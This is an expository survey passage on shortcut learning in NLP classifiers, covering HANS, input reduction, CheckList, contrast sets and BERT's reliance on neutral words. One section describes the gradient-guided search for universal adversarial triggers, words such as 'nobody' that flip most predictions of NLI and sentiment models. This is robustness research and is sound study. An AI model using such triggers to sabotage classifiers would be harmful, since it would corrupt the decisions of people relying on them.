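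Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pre-trained models do better on examples that break a spurious correlation, mainly because they learn more from rare counterexamples. They trained models on MultiNLI, where a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually entailed, and tested them on HANS, which includes many pairs that break this pattern. BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, and the same network without pre-training scored 49.9%. Models that were larger or pre-trained on more data scored higher than BERT.

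MultiNLI itself contains counterexamples, including 727 pairs that are not entailments even though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailments from the training data, starting with those with the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did about as badly as models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

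The models also learned the counterexamples late. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Gradient starvation would produce this delay if the counterexamples were the main source of error left once the model had fitted everything else. Developers who stop training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop too soon.

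Pre-training helped much less with paraphrases. In a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing, but 247 pairs are counterexamples. On a test set of such counterexamples and similar pairs, BERT scored 36.1%, while the network without pre-training scored 40.6%. The paraphrase sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the paraphrases. A few hundred counterexamples can therefore be enough for the patterns in HANS but far too few for paraphrases.

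Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, found a way to predict how many counterexamples to a shortcut are needed. They fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 artificial datasets in which a shortcut also predicted the answer. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't, because "ever" needs a negation that applies to it. A model could instead learn that any sentence with a negation word is grammatical. The researchers varied the share of training examples that contradicted the shortcut from 0% to 50%. They also measured how easily a classifier starting from the pre-trained model could learn to detect the genuine feature and the shortcut.

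The easier the genuine feature was to detect relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the genuine feature was easier to detect than the shortcut, models could learn the right rule without any counterexamples. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had similarly found that networks without pre-training favoured whichever feature was easiest to read from the untrained network, sometimes over a more predictive one. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish that ease of detection causes the preference.

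This result suggests that better pre-training helps most when the genuine feature is hard to detect, as with negation or sentence structure, because any model can easily detect whether a word is present. This benefit may require a lot of pre-training, though. According to *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), RoBERTa comes to prefer linguistic features over surface ones only "eventually".

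Pre-training helps least when the fine-tuning data contain no counterexamples. RoBERTa was pre-trained on about 160 gigabytes of text, but it still learned to associate "book" with positive reviews when Chew and colleagues fine-tuned it on filtered data in which every review containing "book" was positive.

Pre-training can also introduce spurious associations. *LEVI* (2024) shows this with a linear model that starts fine-tuning with a weight on a spurious feature. If the feature never occurs in the fine-tuning data, its value is always zero, so no training step changes the weight. The fine-tuned model keeps the old shortcut and adds any new ones it learns. A sentiment classifier could therefore treat an actor's name as evidence of a positive review even if the name appears in none of its labelled reviews.

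## How a neutral word can carry a correct prediction

Once training has given a neutral word a weight, that weight affects the model's score for every text containing the word, including texts the model labels correctly. For example, in an invented logistic model for film reviews, "Spielberg" has a weight of +0.9 and "dull" a weight of −1.0. The bias and all other weights are zero, including the weight of "triumph", which perhaps never occurred in the training reviews.

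| Review | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Spielberg's latest is a triumph | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| An unknown director's latest is a triumph | 0 | 0.50 |
| Spielberg's latest is dull | −0.1 | 0.48 |
| An unknown director's latest is dull | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The model correctly labels the first review positive, but only because of the name. It would also give 0.71 to "Spielberg's latest is a disaster", since "disaster" has no weight either. With an unknown director, the probability is exactly 0.50. The model predicts "positive" only above 0.5, so it gives a negative label to a review that calls the film a triumph.

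The model also labels the review of Spielberg's dull film correctly, but only narrowly, because the name raises the probability of a positive label from 0.27 to 0.48. A second mention of Spielberg would raise it to 0.69 and make the label wrong. A test that only counts correct labels would count both Spielberg reviews in the table as correct.

The name matters most in borderline texts, as mentions of identity groups do in toxicity detection. A single mention changes the label only when the other words' scores add up to between −0.9 and 0.

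Chew and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a made-up training set in which "performances" occurs in three positive sentences and no negative ones. A model trained on it may label "lackluster performances" as positive, because "lackluster" is not in the training set and the neutral word is the only one the model can use.

A prediction can also depend on neutral words even if none of them has a large weight. Suppose a review contains 30 common words such as "the" and "with", each with a weight of 0.03. Together they add 0.9 to the logit, as much as "Spielberg" does. If nothing else has any weight, deleting one of them lowers the probability by only 0.6 percentage points, so checking the words one at a time would probably reveal nothing. Small weights add up like this only if they mostly have the same sign. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.16 in either direction,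 which gives a probability of 0.54 or 0.46.

### Testing one word at a time

Since a transformer has no single weight per word, Gardner and colleagues measured each word's influence by giving models inputs containing only that word. They chose the words by z-statistic, the number of standard errors between how often a word appears with a label and the rate expected by chance. In SNLI, where chance is one third, a word that appears with a given label in 36% of 10,000 occurrences has a z-statistic of about 5.7, while one that does so in 60% of 20 occurrences has a z-statistic of about 2.5. Common words with a slight imbalance can therefore rank above rare words with a strong one.

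In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for the neutral label, while "there" ranked first for entailment and "near" ranked fifth. These words fit the habits described earlier. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, and the true caption in their instructions began with "There are".

Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a compact version of BERT, after fine-tuning on SNLI, and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. For each word they built two inputs, one with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and one with the reverse. They then averaged the probability the model gave to the word's label across the two inputs.

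They considered only words that occurred at least 20 times and assigned each to the label where its z-statistic was highest. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest.

| Dataset | Label | Difference in average probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | +14.7 |
| SNLI | Neutral | +7.9 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | +12.5 |
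| RTE | Entailment | +2.2 |

If the low-scoring words left the probability of entailment at one third, a rise of 14.7 points would correspond to a weight of about 0.6 in a logistic model, or two thirds of the weight of "Spielberg" in the invented example.

If the model tends to choose a particular label for very short inputs, this tendency affects both groups of words, so the comparison cancels it out. But words with high z-statistics are also likely to be more common, so frequency could explain some of the difference. Gardner and colleagues attribute the small shift on RTE to the dataset's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's, though the model was also different.

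They used one-word inputs because swapping words in real sentences would have produced mostly nonsense. They caution that these unnatural inputs may not fully reflect how a model treats the same words in context. An example from Ravuru and Srivastava supports this caution. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are ten times higher when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". Yet when they checked full sentence pairs, they did not find that BERT or RoBERTa relied on this pattern.

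### Deleting words until the prediction changes

Another way to find what a prediction depends on is to start with the whole text and delete whatever the model doesn't need. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call this input reduction. They define the importance of a word as the amount by which deleting it lowers the probability of the predicted label:

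importance(word) = f(label | text) − f(label | text without the word)

The algorithm scores every word, deletes the least important one and repeats until any further deletion would change the prediction. In "Spielberg's latest is a triumph", the name has an importance of 0.21 and the other words have none, so only "Spielberg" remains, and the prediction still has a probability of 0.71.

In "Spielberg's latest is dull", the model predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.52. The name counts against that prediction, so the algorithm deletes it first, and the probability of "negative" rises to 0.73. The last word left is "dull". Confidence can therefore rise during reduction simply because the deleted word counted against the prediction. A sensible remaining word also doesn't prove that the deleted words were harmless, since the name had almost reversed the label.

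Feng and colleagues applied the method to neural models for SNLI, SQuAD and VQA. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. VQA consists of questions about images. They shortened only the hypothesis or question and left the premise, paragraph or image intact.

Calculating exact importance scores requires a separate run of the model for each word, so they estimated the scores from the gradient, which takes only one forward and one backward pass. The estimate selected the same words for deletion as the exact method. To get the shortest possible inputs, they also tried several deletion sequences, considering up to five of the least important words at each step.

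In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends the money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

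In an SNLI example, the premise was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with 0.977 confidence. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, with 0.706 confidence, although the premise says that the couple are dancing.

To test whether the reduced inputs still made sense to people, the researchers sampled examples that the models had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The models answered both versions correctly, because reduction preserves the prediction.

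| Task | Mean words left | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 for all labels | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.50 for all labels | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.50 for all labels | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced inputs lack the information to support any label. That seems right for "did" but too strong for SNLI. If the workers had guessed without using the remaining words, their three SNLI percentages would add up to about 100, whichever label they preferred, but they add up to 141. Some reduced hypotheses must still have contained usable evidence, probably because the workers could see the premise. If the premise describes people running, a single word like "sleeping" is a fair reason to suspect a contradiction.

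Still, when workers saw the original next to the reduced version and a randomly shortened one of the same length, they had little preference between the two shortened versions. They chose the one from input reduction between 42% and 62% of the time, depending on the task and label.

One question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a paragraph that gives different practice sites for the Broncos and the Panthers. The algorithm deleted "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer. Its confidence stayed near 0.9 as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped only when the algorithm deleted "Where".

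A word's importance score can also change sharply as other words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was deleted. This can't happen in the invented logistic model, where each word's weight is fixed, so deleting one word doesn't change the ranking of the others.

A model's output can also stay the same after heavy deletion simply because the text is redundant. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applied a similar procedure to few-shot prompts, which give a large language model some worked examples before the task. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average while preserving the content of the outputs. But it shortened the examples and instructions, not the text the model had to judge, so the result is only a loose parallel.

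### A learned shortcut or misplaced confidence

A model can make a confident prediction from text cut down to a word that makes no sense on its own for two main reasons. The word may have predicted the label in the training data, in which case the model has learned a shortcut. Or the model may be overconfident, giving a high probability to some label even when the input provides no reason to.

A classifier can be overconfident on meaningless input because softmax always divides the full probability among the available labels. Given a meaningless hypothesis, the model should assign one third to each label, but standard training never encourages this because every training example has a correct label and the loss falls as the model becomes more certain of it.

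Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. They considered whether training for too long caused it, but versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier in training gave similar results.

The word "did" is unlikely to be a shortcut, because it occurs in questions with all sorts of answers and so can't indicate which passage to select. The model might instead have learned to guess the answer from the paragraph alone. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this by training a different SQuAD model with the questions randomly reassigned. That model got an F1 score (here, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 14.8, compared with 79.1 when trained normally. Guessing from the paragraph may explain a few cases, but it doesn't explain why questions shrink to about two words on average.

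A learned shortcut is more plausible for SNLI, where the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the label. Feng and colleagues gave a model with a different design 150 reduced SNLI examples, 50 for each label, and it made the same prediction as the original model on 81.3% of them. If the predictions had come only from quirks of the original model, agreement should have been much closer to a third. The two models probably learned some of the same clues, though they may also have responded to legitimate evidence in the remaining words.

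A more direct test is to train new models only on reduced inputs. These models should do well on reduced test inputs if the remaining words predict the label, but little better than chance if the original model was just overconfident.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran this test on small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. They used a similar deletion procedure to keep the 5% of pixels that mattered most to a network's prediction. New networks trained only on those pixels scored 92.5% on test images reduced in the same way, as high as the score of networks trained and tested on full images. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels scored 50.3%, and people shown 5% of the pixels scored 19.2%. The pixels that looked meaningless to people therefore contained a real pattern in the data.

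Carter and colleagues point out that the earlier work on text did not include this check. Applying it to text would require care, because the original model determines which words remain. If it keeps "nobody" whenever it predicts contradiction, the reduced sentences will indicate the label even more clearly than the original sentences did. Researchers should therefore also count how often each remaining word occurs with each label in the unreduced training data.

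The image results also show that disagreement between models is weak evidence against a shortcut. One network classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but for another network with the same design and a different random start, accuracy on those images was only 25.8%. Accuracy differed because the two networks had learned different patterns, though the patterns in the pixels were real.

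In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested how much of the effect in text comes from shortened inputs being unfamiliar to the model. A model's output on inputs unlike its training data depends partly on its random starting weights, so it is weaker evidence of what the model learned. Hase and colleagues therefore trained BERT on each text twice, once in full and once with most of the tokens hidden, using the same label both times. This made shortened texts familiar and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

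They then searched for the words that best preserved the model's confidence when everything else was hidden, keeping between 5% and 50% of the text. On SNLI, ordinary models' confidence was 1.65 points higher on the selected words than on the full text, while the confidence of models trained on shortened texts was 14.16 points lower. The ordinary models' unfamiliarity with shortened texts therefore explains part of the effect. But the models trained on shortened texts still kept most of their confidence, so a few words often do provide real evidence of the label, whether through a shortcut or through their meaning.

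The additional training made little difference to this measure on four other datasets, but for those the researchers hid only words in the accompanying document and left the question or claim intact.

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the overconfidence directly. They fine-tuned their models to maximise the following sum, in which H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all labels are equally likely:

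Σ log f(correct label | full text) + λ · Σ H(f(· | reduced text))

The first term rewards correct answers on full texts, the second rewards uncertainty on reduced ones, and λ sets the balance between them. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed. The average reduced input grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

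These results fit the view that overconfidence was the main problem on SQuAD. They don't rule out shortcuts on SNLI, since a model could learn to be uncertain when "nobody" is the only word in the input and still rely on that word in a full sentence.

### How much correlated words contribute in full texts

Du and colleagues used LIME to measure how much correlated words contributed to predictions on full texts, using the Chinese question pairs described earlier. LIME is an attribution method, a procedure that scores each word by how much it contributed to a prediction. It makes many variants of a text, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores.

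Words strongly correlated with a label were among the four largest contributors in about 80% of cases on two test sets, and in 68% on a third, which came from a dialogue app. These rates are clearly higher than the roughly 40% expected for a word chosen at random, given that the pairs averaged only 9 to 11 words. But if LIME makes its variants by deleting words, as it commonly does for text, some of the contribution may again reflect the model's response to unfamiliar input.

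The researchers also checked whether the models' predictions were biased towards the labels correlated with these words. For each label, they divided the number of pairs the model gave that label by the number that actually had it. They compared this ratio for all pairs containing a word correlated with the label and for only those in which such a word was the largest contributor to the prediction. On a test set designed to be difficult, the ratio was about 7% higher in the second group for "different meaning" and 6% higher for "same meaning". This comparison is partly circular, because a word is more likely to be the largest contributor when the model has predicted the label correlated with it.

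On the pairs from the dialogue app, the ratio for "same meaning" was 26% higher, but the ratio for "different meaning" was slightly lower. Du and colleagues suspected that another shortcut was hiding the effect, since the models also tended to predict "different meaning" when two questions shared few words, so they looked only at pairs that were at most one edit apart. Among these pairs, the ratio for "different meaning" was 0.086 higher when a correlated word contributed most. This gap shrank to 0.022 as they allowed up to five edits. Low word overlap had apparently already led the models to predict "different meaning" for many of the other pairs, so the correlated words had little further effect.

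## What happens when the input changes slightly

A classifier that relies on a neutral word may change its prediction after an edit that preserves the text's meaning, or fail to change it after an edit that reverses the meaning. The invented film-review model made both errors. Real classifiers do too, though shortcuts are only one of the causes.

### Swapping one neutral word for another

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a way of testing language models that borrows from software engineering. Testers write many small tests of particular abilities, such as handling names or negation, and record how often the model fails each one. CheckList has three kinds of test:

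- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
- An invariance test, as described earlier, makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another.
- A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the prediction more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the tests to sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and to BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film-review sentences. For the invariance tests they edited tweets about airlines. They counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

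| Change to the tweet | Microsoft (%) | Google (%) | Amazon (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word for another neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| One location for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| One person's name for another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Random web address or user name added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

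The last two rows serve as a baseline, because a typo or a random web address is unlikely to have predicted a label in the training data. RoBERTa failed less often when a person's name changed than when two letters changed, and BERT failed only slightly more often. Their failures on names could therefore come mostly from general instability. Google's classifier failed twice as often on locations as on typos, so it may have learned to associate some places with praise or complaint.

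A shortcut should push predictions in a consistent direction, and this happened in one of the other tests. Given simple sentences like "I am a black woman", BERT always predicted "negative" if the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and "positive" for groups such as Asian or straight. The commercial classifiers labeled all these sentences neutral. The test can't show whether BERT learned these associations from the film reviews or from pre-training.

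*What's in a Name?* (2020) looked for the company names that most damaged the performance of a BERT model fine-tuned to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The researchers took 218 test pairs that mentioned a company in both sentences and replaced the company in each pair with up to 50 random names from the Fortune 500. The F1 score was 84.8% with the original names, 79.9% with the worst replacement for each pair and 90.0% with the best. For 86.8% of the pairs, no replacement changed the prediction. The remaining 13.2% includes every pair where at least one replacement changed the prediction, so a single random swap would change far fewer.

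The researchers then checked whether BERT did better on companies that were common in its fine-tuning data, and found that it did not. It did better with "Goldman", which occurred in only four training pairs, and "Facebook", which occurred in none, than with "Microsoft", which occurred in more than 30. They suspect that pre-training is responsible. That is plausible for "Facebook", because fine-tuning can't link a label to a name that isn't in the data. But frequency can't rule out a shortcut with the other names, because a name in four pairs may have had the same label every time, while a name in 30 may have been split evenly between labels.

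The way BERT splits words into tokens may also cause some errors. It splits the name "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and a BERT model for correcting grammar deleted that name from a sentence, perhaps because it treated "In" as a stray preposition. However, the number of pieces in a name made no significant difference overall.

*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) provides better evidence that training data matters. It tested three pre-trained models on five datasets and found that models trained on distantly supervised data, in which a program marks the answers, were sensitive to renaming, while those trained on answers marked by people were relatively robust. Consistent with this, *What's in a Name?* found that changing people's names in SQuAD, which has human-marked answers, lowered BERT's F1 score only from 82.0% to 81.9%.

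SpanBERT, a BERT variant pre-trained to predict stretches of text instead of single tokens, was about as sensitive as BERT in the 2020 paper's experiments but more robust than BERT in the 2021 paper's experiments.

### One added word that changes most predictions

Swapping names changes a model's prediction for a minority of texts, but some words can change it for almost any text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for such words, which they called triggers.

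For NLI, the search starts by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch of examples with the same correct label. It then calculates g, the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label with respect to the vector e of the added word. Replacing that word with one whose vector is e′ changes the loss by approximately:

(e′ − e) · g

The words with the most negative values are the most likely to produce the wrong label. The search tries the 40 best candidates on the batch, keeps the one that works best, and repeats with new batches.

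Wallace and colleagues ran the search on two of the SNLI models that Gururangan and colleagues had tested, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Decomposable Attention Model (DA). They also tried the words it found on a third model that the search had not used, a version of DA with context-dependent word vectors (ELMo). The table shows accuracy on the SNLI test set for some of the words.

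| Correct label | Added word | ESIM (%) | DA (%) | DA with ELMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| | nobody | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| | championship | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| | nobody | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| | sleeping | 6.1 | 15.8 | 28.9 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.4% of the entailed hypotheses as contradictions. With "championship", it labelled 98.4% of them neutral.

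Wallace and colleagues took "no", "tv" and "naked" from the top of the list of words most associated with contradiction in SNLI, ranked by pointwise mutual information, without running a search. Adding "no" to entailed hypotheses cut DA's accuracy to 2.3%, adding "tv" cut it to 1.5%, and adding "naked" cut it to 3.8%. A change in meaning doesn't explain the result for "tv", though it might explain those for "nobody", which a reader could take as a garbled denial, and "championship", which could add a detail that the premise doesn't support.

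Anyone with the dataset could therefore have made the model fail by counting words, which is strong evidence that the model had learned the dataset's artefacts. The words the search found also mostly match the counts. Of the 30 words the paper lists with rankings, 23 are above the 95th percentile for association with the label they trigger, and "nobody" ranks first for contradiction.

The evidence is weaker for sentiment. Wallace and colleagues excluded opinion words from their search, which returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to positive film-review sentences cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding a single word could cut it to 46%. Fiennes is an actor's surname, so it could work as "Spielberg" does, but Wallace and colleagues don't compare the sentiment triggers with word counts.

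Some triggers can't reflect learned correlations. A meaningless four-character string lowered the accuracy of an ELMo-based sentiment model on positive sentences from 89.1% to 51.5%, although the string almost certainly never occurred in the training data. The search had found an unfamiliar input that the model handled badly. A trigger is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the training data links it to the label. None of the NLI or sentiment models tested was a fine-tuned transformer, so accuracy may drop by a different amount in BERT.

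The triggers rarely turned contradictions into entailments or neutral pairs. The five most effective words lowered accuracy on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words, and adding the same word to every hypothesis can't produce that overlap.

### HANS: the same words with a different meaning

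A model that relies on word overlap should make errors when a hypothesis reuses the premise's words but means something different. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built the HANS test set (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three rules that a model might follow.

| Rule | The premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Pair on which the rule fails | MultiNLI pairs for / against |
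|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of the premise's words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 |

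Each rule is a special case of the one above it, and its counts are included in the counts above. (Tu and colleagues, who found 727 counterexamples to the overlap rule, evidently used a looser criterion.)

The overlap rule gives the right answer for 89% of the MultiNLI training pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning that such a difference means contradiction, and still follow the overlap rule everywhere else.

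Partial word overlap is common in the training pairs and also predicts the label, so a model could learn the rule even though it applies to only 0.6% of them. In a balanced sample of MultiNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that 54% of pairs with more than half their words in common were entailments, compared with a third of all pairs. A model that learns from such pairs to treat overlap as evidence of entailment would probably be most confident when the overlap is complete.

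To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in total. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, like "The book read the student". For templates that depend on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each required construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and predictions of "neutral" or "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

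After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% on pairs where the rules give the right answer, depending on the rule. On pairs where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. The next table lists its accuracy on all 15 kinds of non-entailed pair.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT (%) |
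|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 39 |
| | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 25 |
| | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 18 |
| | The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0 |
| | The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 |
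| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived | The actors presented the doctors | 10 |
| | The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 6 |
| | The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | 2 |
| | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor | The senator saw the actor | 1 |
| | The senators paid in the office danced | The senators paid in the office | 0 |
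| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor | The senators ran | 50 |
| | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker | The lawyer saw the banker | 22 |
| | Probably the artists saw the authors | The artists saw the authors | 8 |
| | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author | The athletes saw the author | 1 |
| | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | 0 |

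Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero means BERT consistently gave the wrong answer, even when the only change was swapping the subject and object.

Some sentences in HANS are hard for people too. "The senators paid in the office danced" means that the senators who were paid in the office danced, and many readers have to reread it to see that. Workers on Mechanical Turk scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while BERT averaged 97% on entailed pairs and 12% on non-entailed pairs, a gap that difficulty alone would not produce.

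McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data. They cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT also answered HANS almost perfectly once its training data included similar pairs. So BERT could use word order, but too little in MultiNLI required it to. Unfamiliar constructions may explain part of the failure, as Joshi and colleagues warned, but they probably don't explain the 0% accuracy on subject-object swaps, whose sentences are among the simplest in English.

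In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test with standard training, fine-tuning each model three times. The table shows average accuracy, and its last three columns cover only non-entailed pairs.

| Model | All of HANS (%) | Overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| RoBERTa | 74.5 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |

Always answering "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so BERT's 52.4% is barely better than applying the rules to every pair. RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but more pre-training, avoided most of the simple overlap errors, but it still wrongly labeled about 70% of the subsequence pairs as "entailment".

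Results from a single training run can mislead. BERT's 9.5% on overlap has a standard deviation of 9.8 points across the three runs, which differed only in random seed. Training time may also matter, since Tu and colleagues found that models learn the counterexamples late.

### Editing real texts

HANS consists of artificial sentences about doctors and senators. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a similar test based on real texts. An expert, ideally one of the dataset's creators, slightly edits a test item, usually in a way that changes the correct label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

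One negative film review says that "gags are copious" but that the film fails to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the gags are "hilarious", the film connects deeply, and the correct label is positive. In a dataset about the order of events, an expert changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked". The edits leave most of the text unchanged, so any artefacts in the original should still be able to mislead the model.

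The experts didn't look at a model's predictions while editing, because that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses. For most datasets each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours.

Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. They tested ten datasets, and scores on the edited items were between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower than on the original test sets. Four of the datasets involve choosing a label for a text:

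| Task | Model | Original (%) | Edited (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Which of two events came first (MATRES) | CogCompTime2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |

Consistency figures are hard to compare across datasets because sets with more edits give a model more chances to fail. BoolQ has almost five edits per set, while IMDb has one.

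On IMDb, BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, and it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Because the two error rates add up to 22.0%, BERT almost never got both versions wrong, assuming that it was as accurate on the edited reviews' originals as on the whole test set. There are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, so getting exactly one version right means giving both the same label. BERT's prediction therefore stayed the same for more than a fifth of the reviews when the opinion was reversed.

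The edited reviews were not harder for people. Members of the research team who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. But on Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so greater difficulty explains part of the model's 15-point drop there.

A low score on a contrast set doesn't show which words are responsible, because the unedited part of a review may contain opinion words that still suggest the old label as well as a director's name. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove that a model has learned the task, because no expert can try every possible edit.

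Some of CheckList's tests show the same insensitivity to meaning. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the film-review sentences in its validation data that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of tests like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where the right answer is positive or neutral. RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of them. BERT gave too much weight to "awful", an opinion word, so reliance on neutral words doesn't explain these failures.

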